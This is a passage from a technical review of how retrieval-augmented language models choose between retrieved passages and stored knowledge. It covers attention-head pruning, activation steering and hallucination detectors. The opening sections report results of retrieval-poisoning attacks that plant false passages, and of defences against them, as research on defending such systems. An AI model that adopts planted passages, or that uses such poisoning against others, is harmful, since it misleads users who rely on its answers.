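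Measured attack success also depends on what researchers count as a success. Many count any answer that contains the planted phrase, even if the model mentions the phrase only to reject it. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested the defence TrustRAG on 100 HotpotQA questions with one planted text each. The phrase appeared in 60 answers both with and without TrustRAG. A language model judged that 35 answers endorsed the phrase without TrustRAG and 11 with it. Without TrustRAG, instructing the answering model to be cautious about unreliable evidence raised endorsements from 35 to 61.

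*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that deletes the most suspicious cluster of similar passages. With this defence, PoisonedRAG's original texts succeeded at most 8 percent of the time against GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. In a test on an older model, an attacker who knew how the defence worked and adapted to it succeeded 23 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent when there was no defence. Planted texts resemble one another, but agreement between sources is also normally a reason to trust them. When there was no attack and genuine passages made the same point in different words, the defence deleted some of them, and accuracy fell from 90 to 72 percent.

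Newer models still adopt planted answers, at rates that vary widely. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports success rates of 47 percent for GPT-5.3, 60 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 93 percent for Llama 4. Each model had only 15 trials, so the first two rates differ by two trials. *DenialRAG* (2026), which includes tests on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, found that no single attack was strongest on every model. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) found that light filters were not enough against its attack, and that combining defences at the search and answering stages worked best.

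### Why no fixed preference is right

Relying more on memory protects a model from false passages, but it also preserves outdated answers. Keeping up with changing facts is a main reason to use retrieval, yet *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that passages were less likely to persuade models about facts that change over time or are disputed.

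Suppose a system receives 1,000 questions. The model answers 47 percent of them correctly from memory, as GPT-4o did in *ClashEval*. An assumed 90 percent of the passages are true, whether or not the model knows the answer. The table shows how many questions fall into each case and which rule gives the correct answer.

| | Memory correct | Memory wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Passage true | 423: both rules | 477: only "always follow the passage" |
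| Passage false | 47: only "never follow the passage" | 53: neither rule |

Always following the passage gives 423 + 477 = 900 correct answers, or 90 percent. Never following it gives 423 + 47 = 470, or 47 percent. A model that always chose the better source would score 94.7 percent. Choosing the passage at random for a fixed share f of the questions gives an accuracy of

0.90f + 0.47(1 − f)

which is never higher than 90 percent. A compromise between the two rules therefore gains nothing unless the model can tell the cases apart.

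A slight ability to tell true passages from false ones may not be enough. If GPT-4o behaved as it did in *ClashEval*, and answered correctly whenever its memory and the passage were both right, it would score about 87 percent on this mix. It would get about 15 answers right by trusting its memory over a false passage, but about 46 wrong by failing to use a true one. Making it rely more on the passage would raise its score here, but lower it on questions that an attacker had targeted, where nearly every passage was false.

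A fixed steering coefficient applies this push to every question. To improve accuracy on a mixture of cases, a steering method needs a signal that helps show which source is right. Wu and colleagues' confidence rule uses one such signal, but a model can be confident about a fact that has since changed. The steering experiments therefore have to establish whether a model's activations carry information about which source is right, or only about which one the model will use.

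## Finding the parts of the network that copy and the parts that recall

Even when a retrieved passage is accurate and relevant, a model may contradict it or add claims it does not support. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that such errors have two causes inside the network: information that attention heads copy from the passage gets lost before it reaches the answer, and MLPs in later layers add too much from memory. This account relies on the common view that attention copies and MLPs recall. Other experiments from 2024 intervened on these components directly and found that the two roles are less cleanly divided, which affects how to interpret *ReDeEP*'s measurements.

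### Retrieval heads

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the heads that copy by hiding a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asking models about it. One sentence said that the best thing to do in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. They chose sentences that the models could not have supplied from memory.

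A head counts as copying a token if the model outputs that token while the head gives its highest attention weight to the same token in the hidden sentence. A head's retrieval score is the share of the sentence's tokens that it copies, so a head that copies nine tokens out of ten scores 0.9. When scores were averaged over about 600 tests per model, only 3 to 6 percent of heads scored above 0.1, the threshold for a retrieval head, and 45 to 73 percent scored zero.

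The score alone shows only a correlation, because a head can attend to a word without causing the model to output it. To test for causation, Wu and colleagues switched heads off. Without the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5 percent of the total, every model's score on the hidden-sentence test fell below 50. Switching off random heads had a much smaller effect. With some of its retrieval heads off, a model mentioned the sandwich but left out the park, and with all of them off it recommended the Golden Gate Bridge. On questions about recent news articles, Mistral 7B's score fell by up to 23.1 percent.

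Switching off these heads barely changed the answers Mistral gave directly from memory, but it harmed step-by-step reasoning, in which the model must refer back to the question and its own earlier steps. Retrieval heads therefore copy from any earlier text, including text the model has just written.

*Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the retrieval score can miss heads that use a passage without copying it word for word. *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) identified "contextual heads", which control how much attention a model gives to relevant text. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, only five of the top 20 contextual heads were also among the top 20 retrieval heads.

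Wu and colleagues also found that fine-tuned models use largely the same retrieval heads as their base models. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) supports this only in part. In one small model tested there, all the original retrieval heads remained during further pretraining, but the average number rose from four to seven.

### Pruning memory heads and context heads

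The hidden-sentence test leaves out knowledge conflicts, because the model has no stored answer to compete with the text. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) created conflicts with prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?" It used only questions the model could answer correctly from memory.

Jin and colleagues set the output of attention or MLPs in GPT-2 XL to zero, a few neighbouring layers at a time. Removing early MLPs greatly changed the probability of the answer, while removing late ones had little or no effect. In the middle and late layers, the attention updates at the last position mattered most. They then converted each attention and MLP update at that position directly into vocabulary scores. The top-scoring token matched the model's final answer far more often for attention than for MLPs, whether the answer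 came from the passage or from memory.

They also blocked attention from the last position to individual words. When the model was going to answer "Paris", blocking attention to "Rome" made "Paris" more likely, as expected. Blocking attention to "France" in the passage made "Paris" less likely, so part of the remembered answer had reached the end of the prompt through attention to that word. An attention head can therefore carry a remembered answer to the end of the prompt, as Meng and colleagues had proposed.

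To separate "memory heads" from "context heads", Jin and colleagues patched one head at a time. They took its output from a run in which an unknown-word token replaced "Rome", and held every other head at its normal output. A head's importance for the passage's answer is the change in the gap between the two answers:

S = [P(Rome) − P(Paris)] before patching − [P(Rome) − P(Paris)] after patching

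If the gap is 0.30 before patching and 0.10 after, the head scores 0.20 and favours the passage. A similar calculation finds heads that favour memory. The method, PH3, then prunes the heads that work against the desired source by setting their outputs to zero.

The table gives results for Llama 2 7B as percentages of answers. Jin and colleagues chose the heads using only the short prompts about capitals, then tested the pruned models on all five sets.

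| Questions | Memory, original model | Memory, pruned to favour memory | Passage, original model | Passage, pruned to favour the passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, short prompts | 46.3 | 98.1 | 53.7 | 97.4 |
| Capitals, longer documents | 95.5 | 98.0 | 4.0 | 73.4 |
| Official languages | 18.8 | 73.7 | 80.3 | 99.9 |
| Countries | 52.9 | 76.9 | 46.8 | 94.7 |
| Continents | 30.9 | 90.5 | 69.1 | 99.4 |

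This is strong causal evidence that some groups of heads bias the model toward one source over the other, and that their influence extends beyond the questions used to find them. A prompt can sometimes have a similar effect. Telling Llama 2 7B to use the passage raised its score on the short capital prompts to 96.6 percent, almost as high as pruning did, but left it at 2.2 percent on the longer documents.

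The evidence from realistic retrieval is weaker. On 1,000 items from Natural Questions, each with five retrieved passages, pruning improved recall of the correct answer by 6.2 percent on average. Jin and colleagues did not test what other abilities the models lost, and they warn that the pruned heads may have other functions.

Whether a head acts as a "memory head" or a "context head" also depends on the prompt. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) compared passages in which only the answer had changed with more coherent false passages. Of the four context heads with the largest effect on the first kind, two had the opposite effect on the second. The same head could favour memory or the passage depending on what earlier layers had written to the residual stream. According to the summary in *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), the effect of combining several interventions also differed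 from the sum of their separate effects. That paper concludes that changing a single head may not steer a model reliably.

These reversals do not invalidate the PH3 results, because PH3 prunes groups of heads and most of its test prompts shared a simple format. But they mean we can't safely assume that a head found on one kind of passage will do the same job on another. Memory heads also appear when there is no conflict. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), a study of factual recall, describes heads that specialise in information about the subject of a question, the relation it asks about, or both.

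### Relevance and copying in Atlas

Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, studied how a model uses a passage it is given. They used Atlas, a language model pretrained together with its retriever. In Atlas, an encoder processes the question and passage, and a decoder writes the answer. The table shows Atlas's answers to "What is the capital of Sweden?" with four different passages.

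| Passage | Answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| In 1634, Milan became the official capital of Sweden. | Milan | 95% |
| Milan became well-known in Sweden since 1634. | Milan | 98% |
| In 1634, Milan became the official capital of Italy. | Stockholm | 64% |
| Milan has been the capital since 1634. | Stockholm | 51% |

Whatever Atlas computes about relevance is crude. The model copies the name with more confidence from the second passage than from the first, even though the second doesn't say that Milan is a capital.

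Farahani and Johansson used causal mediation analysis, a form of activation patching that measures how much of an effect passes through one internal state. Their outcome was

Y = log [P(false answer) / P(true answer)]

In the first experiment, the researchers ran Atlas with a true passage and inserted states from a run in which the passage gave a false answer. Inserting the states at the answer's tokens changed Y the most. When they stopped the MLPs from responding to the inserted state, much of the effect disappeared, especially in the middle layers. Stopping attention from responding reduced the effect less. They suggest that the MLPs convert the copied word into a form the decoder can use. That explanation is untested, but the experiment is causal evidence that copying in Atlas needs MLPs.

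The second experiment tested what triggers copying. The passage now always gave a false answer, and the researchers added noise to the words for the subject ("Sweden") or the relation ("capital of"), then restored one state at a time. In early layers, restoring the subject or relation tokens most affected whether the model copied. In later layers, restoring the answer tokens had the most effect. Farahani and Johansson conclude that Atlas first evaluates whether the passage is relevant and then extracts the answer.

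Part of this order follows from the design. Noise on "Sweden" leaves the vector for "Milan" unchanged at the input, so restoring "Milan" there can have no effect. The later shift is more informative because it means information about the subject and relation reaches the answer's position before the model copies the answer. The results were similar with real retrieved documents. However, Atlas was trained with a retriever, so ordinary language models may work differently. Some evidence that they work similarly comes from GPT-2 XL, where Jin and colleagues found that information from the question reached the last position before the answer did.

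### ReDeEP's two scores

Sun and colleagues wanted to measure copying and recall separately in naturally written responses. They used Llama 2 7B Chat and RAGTruth, a collection of summaries, answers and business descriptions in which human annotators marked statements that the source contradicted or did not support. The study counts these marked statements as hallucinations.

The external context score measures how closely a generated token matches the part of the passage that an attention head selects. For each head and each new token, the calculation takes the 10 percent of passage tokens with the highest attention weights. It averages their last-layer vectors to get e, then compares e with the last-layer vector x of the new token:

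external context score = (e · x) / (‖e‖ ‖x‖)

The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which equals 1 when they point the same way. It is high when a head attends to text similar in meaning to what the model is writing.

The parametric knowledge score measures how much a layer's MLP changes the prediction. The calculation applies the model's final matrix to the residual stream just before and just after the MLP, as if the network ended there. This gives two probability distributions, p and q, and the score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them:

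parametric knowledge score = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), with m = (p + q) / 2

KL(p ‖ m) is the sum of p ln(p / m) over the vocabulary. Suppose that "Lyon" and "Paris" are the only possible tokens. If an MLP lowers the probability of "Lyon" from 80 to 30 percent, the score is about 0.13, compared with about 0.002 if the probability falls only to 75 percent.

Both scores for a response are averages over its tokens. Of the model's 1,024 attention heads, 1,006 had a higher external context score in truthful responses than in hallucinated ones. The parametric knowledge score was higher in hallucinated responses, especially in later layers. Heads that appeared, based on their weights, to copy tokens tended to show larger differences between the two groups, with a correlation of 0.41.

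This evidence is all correlational, and neither score isolates what its name suggests. The external context score compares every head's selection with the same vector for the new token. A faithful response usually resembles its source, which could raise the score for nearly all heads, including those that did not help produce the response. The parametric knowledge score is symmetric, so an MLP that raises "Lyon" from 30 to 80 percent scores the same 0.13 as one that lowers it from 80 to 30. It also cannot distinguish an MLP that recalls a fact from one that helps to copy, as the MLPs in Atlas do. *FACTUM* (2026) adds that applying the final matrix partway through the network does not reliably show what the residual stream contains.

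### Testing the cause of the errors

Sun and colleagues checked whether the model had failed to attend to the relevant text. They took the part of the source that received the most attention while the model wrote a hallucinated statement, and asked GPT-4o whether that part could reveal the error. It could in 77.5 percent of cases. The model had usually attended to the right text, so the information must have been lost later or failed to affect the answer. The researchers suggest that other heads suppress the information from the copying heads, but they did not test this.

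They then replaced the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random numbers and, in a separate test, multiplied the output of five late MLPs by ten. Both changes made the truthful responses less probable than the same changes to neighbouring heads or MLPs did. This is causal evidence that the chosen components affect truthful responses. It does not establish that their much smaller natural variation produces hallucinations, since multiplying an MLP's output by ten creates activations that the network would never normally have.

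Their method for reducing hallucinations, AARF, is a better test because it tries to correct errors. When a token's hallucination score passes a threshold, AARF strengthens the copying heads and weakens the late MLPs. On RAGTruth, it multiplied the heads' outputs by 5 and the MLPs' outputs by 0.2. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o, this reduced hallucinations "to a certain extent". But AARF changes the heads and MLPs together, so this result doesn't establish that each of them causes hallucinations. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) overstates these results by calling both causes "causally validated".

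### Detecting unsupported answers

A detector can be useful even if its signals do not cause the errors. ReDeEP adds up the parametric knowledge scores of selected MLPs and subtracts the external context scores of selected heads, with a weight for each group:

hallucination score = a × Σ parametric scores − b × Σ context scores

Sun and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated response scores higher than a randomly chosen faithful one. Guessing gives 0.5. On RAGTruth, ReDeEP reached 0.746 for Llama 2 7B, compared with 0.729 for the best existing method they tested. The corresponding scores were 0.824 and 0.809 for Llama 2 13B, and 0.752 and 0.709 for Llama 3 8B.

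Adding the MLP score to the context score raised the AUC on RAGTruth by only 0.01 to 0.02 in the version that scores each token, and by 0.04 to 0.10 in a faster version that scores whole chunks of text. The best token-level setting for Llama 3 8B used 30 of the model's 32 MLPs, which fits poorly with the idea that a few late MLPs are responsible.

In *InterpDetect*, Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied the chunk version to questions about company financial reports. They computed the scores in Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, and trained a classifier on the scores from all its heads and layers. Truthful responses again had higher context scores, and hallucinated ones had higher MLP scores in later layers. But they did not find ReDeEP's link with copying heads.

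The classifier also worked on answers by a larger model, GPT-4.1 mini. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hallucinated answers it caught with the share of its alarms that were correct, was 75.4 percent. GPT-5 scored 76.9 percent when prompted to check the same answers. The small classifier caught 94 percent of the hallucinated answers, but 37 percent of its alarms were false. An automatic detector and two language models, rather than people, labeled the answers. The classifier had trained on labels of the same kind, which probably helped it in this comparison.

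The detector may work largely by comparing the answer with the source, whatever process produced the answer. Qwen3-0.6B wrote none of GPT-4.1 mini's answers, so its activations cannot have caused the errors in them. In the chunk version, the heads only select a piece of the source, and a separate embedding model measures that piece's similarity to the answer.

### RAGLens

ReDeEP chooses its signals in advance, based on a theory of what attention and MLPs do. Xiong, He and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, instead searched SAE features for any that predicted hallucinations. Their detector, RAGLens, runs the question, passages and answer through a model and records the features at each answer token. For feature k, it keeps only the highest value across the T tokens of the answer:

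z̄_k = max(z_1,k, …, z_T,k)

If a feature has the values 0, 0, 3 and 0 over four tokens, the pooled value is 3. The average would be 0.75, and it would be even smaller in a longer answer, so averaging could hide one invented date in a long paragraph.

RAGLens then ranks the features by mutual information, which measures how much a feature's pooled value reduces uncertainty about whether the answer is hallucinated. Suppose half the answers are hallucinated, and a feature is active in 80 percent of those and 20 percent of the others. Its activity provides about 0.28 bits of information, where 1 bit would settle the question. A feature that is equally common in both groups provides none. RAGLens keeps the top 1,000 features and learns a curve f_j for each, which converts the feature's value into evidence for or against a hallucination:

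log [p / (1 − p)] = b + f_1(z̄_1) + … + f_1000(z̄_1000)

Here p is the probability of a hallucination. Because the features' contributions are added together, a user can see which features triggered a warning and where in the answer they were active.

The table gives the AUC values that Xiong and colleagues report. Dolly is a smaller dataset in which every source is accurate. RAGAS prompts another language model to check each statement, and ITI is an earlier method that reads attention activations.

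| Detector | RAGTruth, Llama 2 7B | Dolly, Llama 2 7B | RAGTruth, Llama 2 13B | Dolly, Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGLens | 0.841 | 0.876 | 0.896 | 0.857 |
| ReDeEP | 0.746 | 0.795 | 0.824 | 0.842 |
| RAGAS | 0.729 | 0.665 | 0.754 | 0.641 |
| ITI | 0.671 | 0.549 | 0.850 | 0.653 |

RAGLens did best in all four columns, though its lead over ReDeEP in the last is small. When Xiong and colleagues used many dimensions of the ordinary activations instead of SAE features, performance was similar, so the advantage does not come from extra information in the SAE. SAE features did better when the detector could use only a few dimensions, because they concentrate the relevant information.

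How well detectors worked on new material depended on their training data. A Llama 2 7B detector trained on RAGTruth, which covers varied tasks, scored 0.80 on AggreFact, a set of summaries, but one trained on AggreFact scored only 0.53 on RAGTruth, close to guessing. *RAGognizer* (2026) similarly found that signals learned from answers given with passages transferred only partly to questions asked without them. *CORTEX* (2026) tries to isolate a passage's influence by comparing a model's internal states with and without it.

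Xiong and colleagues also tested what activates a feature in Llama 3.1 8B that responds to precise numbers the source does not support. In one example, a news report said that eligibility for a medal had been renewed from January 1, and the model's summary added the year 2021. The feature's activity at the date fell sharply when the researchers edited the report to say 2021, but the feature stayed active when they edited it to say 2023. In another example, removing the source also reduced the feature's activity. These edits are causal evidence that the feature responds to a mismatch with the supplied text, at least in the cases tested.

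### Using the features to improve answers

Xiong and colleagues applied RAGLens to 450 outputs from Llama 2 7B and used its findings to prompt the same model for revisions. One prompt said only that the output contained hallucinations, and the other also listed the suspicious words. The table gives the percentage of outputs that each judge considered hallucinated. The human annotators judged only 45 of the outputs.

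| Version | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | o3 | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.8 | 37.8 | 64.4 | 71.1 |
| Revised after a general warning | 42.2 | 36.4 | 60.4 | 62.2 |
| Revised with suspicious words listed | 39.1 | 34.2 | 58.9 | 55.6 |

Listing the words helped more than a general warning, but the improvement was modest. It lowered the hallucination rate by only four to six percentage points, as measured by the automatic judges. The drop was larger in the human evaluation, but it amounts to seven fewer hallucinated outputs out of 45.

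A feature in Llama 3.1 8B was active just before unsupported numbers and dates, and higher values predicted hallucinations. Yet raising it prevented one in an example where the model had written "at the age of" about a person whose age the source did not mention. With the feature set to 0, the model continued with "25", and with −20 it continued with "30", but with 20 it wrote "an unspecified age". Xiong and colleagues interpret the feature as a sign that the coming detail may be unsupported, which the model normally fails to act on. Suppressing the feature because it predicts hallucinations would therefore have removed a possible warning without preventing the error.

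They report only a few such examples, so the finding may not hold for other features. Some features become active only after the model has started writing the false detail, which is too late to prevent it. Xiong and colleagues therefore used written feedback rather than steering.

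## A single direction that switches between passage and memory

Pruning attention heads can push a model toward the passage or toward its memory, but the effect of a single head can reverse when the wording of the passage changes. Minder and colleagues looked for a simpler control and found one in Llama-3.1-8B, a single direction in the residual stream whose value determines which source the answer comes from. When they set this value by hand, with no instruction in the prompt, a fine-tuned version of the model could give either the passage's answer or the remembered one, depending on the value, for 83 percent of questions. A direction whose value selects between two behaviours is a mode-switching feature.

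### The task and pair accuracy

Runs in which the model answers from the passage may differ from runs in which it answers from memory in many other ways, such as the subject of the question or the length of the text. Minder and colleagues removed these differences by putting each passage and question in two prompts that differ only in an instruction. One prompt contains "Only consider the context in answering the query" and the other contains "Ignore the context in answering the query". Any difference between the activations of the two runs therefore comes from the instruction.

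The passages come from Fakepedia, a collection of paragraphs that a language model wrote to support false claims. A harder version of the test requires an extra step of reasoning, and a third test uses arithmetic instead of facts.

| Test | Passage | Question | Answer if following | Answer if ignoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step | A paragraph about Tehran, the capital of Madagascar | Tehran, the capital of | Madagascar | Iran |
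| Multi-step | London is the capital of France, and Tunis is in the same country as London | What country is Tunis in? | France | Tunisia |
| Arithmetic | 5 = 9 | (5 + 1) / 2 = | 5 | 3 |

Pair accuracy counts a question as correct only if the model gives the right answer under both instructions:

pair accuracy = (1/N) Σ [answer when following = passage's answer] × [answer when ignoring = memory's answer]

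Each bracket equals 1 if its statement is true and 0 otherwise, and N is the number of questions. A model that always answers from the passage gets half the prompts right, but its pair accuracy is zero. If a model is right 90 percent of the time under each instruction, its pair accuracy is between 80 and 90 percent, depending on how many of its errors fall on the same questions. Unlike the passage score on NQ-Swap, pair accuracy cannot improve just because a model relies more on the passage.

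Minder and colleagues needed models that could do the task before they could study how models do it, so they fine-tuned the attention weights of instruct models (versions trained to follow instructions) on 2,048 single-step examples. The fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2 reached a pair accuracy of 85 to 95 percent. Llama did nearly as well without fine-tuning, at about 88 percent, when the prompt included ten worked examples. On the multi-step test, the fine-tuned Llama lost a little accuracy and the Llama given worked examples lost much more. Both did far worse on arithmetic.

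They also tried expressing the instruction as a number, either "Context weight: 1.00" or "Context weight: 0.00". A Llama model trained on the numbers also handled the written instructions well, but one trained on the written instructions had more trouble with the numbers.

### Which layers carry the instruction

Minder and colleagues then patched activations from one run of the fine-tuned Llama model into another, replacing only the attention output at the last position. To check this choice, they instead patched the output of every MLP at that position, between two prompts with different remembered answers. At layer 27, the patched-in answer had an average probability of 54 percent, compared with 86 percent when they patched attention in just seven layers.

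Llama has 32 layers, so there are more than four billion possible sets of layers to patch. Minder and colleagues built a set in stages. To track the answer across layers, they used a decoding method in which the model itself turns an intermediate state into token probabilities. They patched layers from the bottom up until the answer from the other run had a high probability at some layer. Then they removed layers from the patch, starting with the lowest, for as long as that probability stayed high. Finally, they added any later layers that suppressed the answer again.

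| What differs between the two runs | Instruction in the prompts | Attention layers that carry the difference |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction | One of each | 12 to 16 |
| The remembered answer (Paris or Rome) | Ignore the passage | 13 to 18, and 24 |
| The passage's answer (London or Rome) | Follow the passage | From about 24 |

Patching layers 12 to 16 reliably switched the model's answer between the passage and memory. The patch may have carried the answer itself, such as "London", into the other run, or only a signal to use the passage, which later layers then acted on.

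The timing suggests that the model uses a signal to choose between the passage and its memory. When the researchers patched activations from a run told to follow the passage into a run told to ignore it, the model answered "London", but the decoded probability of "London" stayed low until after layer 24, eight layers above the patch. If the model had built up support for both answers and output the stronger one, that probability should have risen soon after layer 16. Minder and colleagues suggest that layers 12 to 16 record which source to use, and that layer 24 then loads the answer from that source. When they left layer 24 out of the patch, they could not effectively transfer either kind of answer.

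The evidence is weaker for switching from the passage to memory. At layer 13, attention begins to bring the remembered answer to the last position, so a patch from a run in which the model was told to ignore the passage may carry part of "Paris" with it. The decoding method can also miss an answer if the model holds it in a form that the method cannot translate. Intervening on sets of layers other than 12 to 16 also produced the switch.

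A switch is compatible with the memory heads and context heads that Jin and colleagues found by patching, since the signal in the middle layers could determine how strongly those heads act later. The patching experiments did not test this, because they replaced the output of all the heads in a layer together.

### Replacing one component

If the layer-16 state records a choice between two sources, a single number might be enough to represent it. To find that number, Minder and colleagues adapted distributed alignment search, a method that learns which part of a state to patch. They looked for a vector u of length 1 and defined the matrix

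P = uuᵀ

Multiplying a state h by P gives (u · h)u, the part of h that lies along u. The number u · h is the component of h along u. The rest of h is (I − P)h, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged.

Take a source run s and a target run t that differ only in the instruction. The patch keeps everything in the target state except its component along u, which it replaces with the component from the source state:

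h̃_t = (I − P)h_t + Ph_s

Training adjusts u to make the source run's answer as probable as possible, while the model's weights stay fixed:

loss = −(1/N) Σ log p(source answer | target prompt, patched state)

Suppose the target prompt says to ignore the passage and the source prompt says to follow it. The loss is low when swapping this one component makes the model answer "London". The training pairs also include the reverse case, so swapping the component along u also has to change "London" to "Paris".

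Once u is known, the intervention no longer needs a source run. It sets the component to a constant c:

h̃ = (I − P)h + cu = h + (c − u · h)u

For Llama, Minder and colleagues chose c = 6 for the passage and c = −6 for memory, using a separate set of questions. Suppose a state has a component of 5 and the experimenter wants the answer from memory. The component has to fall from 5 to −6, so the new state is

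h̃ = h + (−6 − 5)u = h − 11u

If the component had been −4, the new state would be h − 2u. Ordinary steering with a fixed coefficient would subtract the same amount from both states, so their components would still differ. This intervention always sets the component to the same value, so a state that already points strongly toward memory moves only slightly.

As a two-dimensional example, suppose the direction is u = (0.6, 0.8) and the state is h = (4.6, 2.8). The component of h along u is 0.6 × 4.6 + 0.8 × 2.8 = 5. Subtracting 11u from h gives (−2, −6), whose component along u is 0.6 × (−2) + 0.8 × (−6) = −6. The component along the perpendicular direction, (0.8, −0.6), stays at 2. The real layer-16 state has 4,096 numbers, and the intervention leaves the 4,095 components perpendicular to u unchanged.

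### Results in tuned and untuned models

To test steering, Minder and colleagues deleted the instruction from each prompt and set the component at one layer to 6 for one answer and −6 for the other. The two prompts were then identical, so without steering the model would have given the same answer twice and scored zero. With steering, the fine-tuned model reached a pair accuracy of 83 percent, compared with 95 percent when it had written instructions and no steering. Setting this one value therefore replaced most of the instruction's effect.

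The same vector also worked in models without this fine-tuning. In the original instruct model, with no worked examples, steering reached 73 percent, well above written instructions. This is good evidence that fine-tuning did not create the mechanism, because the later layers of the original model already responded to u.

The base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions, scored 0 percent without examples. With ten examples in the prompt, steering raised its score above 83 percent, higher than it scored with written instructions. The vector therefore seems to select between sources only if the model is already answering the question in the expected form. Steering had relatively little effect on a fine-tuned version of the base model. Minder and colleagues suggest this is because its weights had moved furthest from those of the model in which they learned u.

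They repeated the procedure for Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. Each family needed its own vector, and each vector again transferred from the fine-tuned instruct model to the original instruct and base models. The constants were very different:

| Model | Value for the passage | Value for memory |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6 | −6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 150 | −100 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | −5 | 5 |

The reversed signs for Mistral mean nothing, because u and −u define the same line and training may find either. The values for Gemma show that 6 is not a general measure of how strongly a model relies on a passage. Anyone who applies the method to another model has to find the constants again.

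Minder and colleagues also measured the component without intervening. For each version of Llama, they averaged u · h over prompts with an instruction to follow the passage and over prompts with an instruction to ignore it, then took the difference between the two averages. Versions with larger differences tended to do better on the task, with a correlation of 0.908. For Gemma and Mistral, the correlations were above 0.87. These results link u to the model's normal processing of instructions. The causal evidence comes from the steering results, since a correlation across a handful of related versions would be weak evidence of cause on its own.

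The vector also worked on the multi-step and arithmetic tests, where steering matched or beat written instructions. But written instructions worked less well on those tests, especially arithmetic, so they were an easier baseline to beat. Minder and colleagues note that both fine-tuning and steering seemed to work better when the model could copy its answer from the passage. In the arithmetic example, the passage states that 5 equals 9, and the model must use that value to compute (9 + 1) / 2. A direction that reliably makes a model repeat a name may be less useful when a retrieved document supplies only one step of the reasoning.

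### What a learned direction can prove

Training optimized u to change the answer, whether or not the model normally uses that direction to choose a source. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, measured how much this kind of training can exaggerate an effect. They compared learned directions with copying the whole state from the source run, which requires no training. In one test on film reviews, they trained a direction in the final state of Qwen2.5-0.5B with the same kind of loss that Minder and colleagues used. Copying the component along that direction moved the answer three times as far as copying the whole state. When they instead trained the direction to match the effect of the whole state, most of the excess disappeared. They found similar excesses in most of the places they tested in the network.

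Copying part of a state can affect the output more than copying the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz give an example with a state of two numbers. Switching the prompt raises the first number by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. The output depends only on the second number, so copying the whole state does not change it. The diagonal direction is u = (0.71, 0.71), and the change in the state has a component of 0.71 along u. Copying only that component adds 0.71 × (0.71, 0.71), or about (0.5, 0.5), to the state. This raises the second number by 0.5 and so changes the output, even though switching the prompt changes neither.

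*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls this an interpretability illusion. The learned direction combines two parts of the state. The first varies with the prompt but has no effect on the output, while the second is dormant and affects the output only when something pushes it to unusual values.

The complete illusion does not explain the result for Llama. In an early experiment, Minder and colleagues copied the whole residual-stream state at the last position and found that the answer switched from about layer 16. Information about the instruction therefore passes through the state where they learned u. But u could still combine the direction the model uses with dormant ones that increase the effect. Because u transfers to untuned models and new tests, it probably does not depend on quirks of the training questions. Its effect could still be exaggerated, because related models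 may share the same dormant directions.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested base models and copied components between runs instead of setting them to constants, so their figures do not apply directly to the ±6 intervention. That intervention's success is strong evidence that u can control which source the model uses, but weaker evidence that the model normally uses exactly this direction to choose.

A direction calculated as a difference of means is a useful comparison because it isn't trained to have a large effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that, under some simplifying assumptions, copying the component along such a direction has about the same effect as copying the whole state.

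### Choice of source or obedience to an instruction

Minder and colleagues learned u from instructions, so it might represent some form of obedience rather than a choice of source, but the design rules out a general tendency to obey. They trained u only on questions that the model had answered correctly under both instructions. The model had obeyed in every run, so such a tendency could not distinguish the two groups. Steering also worked when the prompt contained no instruction to obey.

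The direction u might more broadly control how much any text in the prompt, including an instruction, overrides what the model would otherwise produce. Minder and colleagues leave open whether it affects instruction-following in general.

In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a direction that can change whether a model answers from memory or from a passage, and they found it without using explicit instructions. They ran each question alone and again after a false passage, and kept the questions that the model answered correctly when alone but with the passage's answer when the passage was present. The direction is the difference between the model's mean activations in the two cases, taken at the last position. On NQ-Swap, applying it at layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B could raise the share of answers from memory from 33.7 to 56.8 percent, or the share from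 the passage from 49.4 to 55.5 percent. In the same test, the method of Minder and colleagues also moved answers both ways, but by only 2.9 points toward the passage.

They then used the direction learned on NQ-Swap to push models toward the prompt in tests of how well they follow general instructions, such as to keep to a required length or format. On IFEval, the share of prompts for which a model satisfied every instruction rose by 1.3 to 1.4 points in three models and by 4.3 in Mistral. On FollowBench, the gains were 0.4 to 2.6 points. Many of these gains are about as large as the margins of error that Lou and colleagues report.

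The effect was much larger on MemoTrap, which asks for an unusual ending to a familiar phrase, so that the instruction conflicts with the ending the model has memorised. The same direction raised the share of phrases that Llama ended as requested from 30.0 to 53.3 percent. Together, these results suggest that the direction has little effect on instruction-following in general, but a large effect when text in the prompt, even an instruction, conflicts with something the model has memorised.

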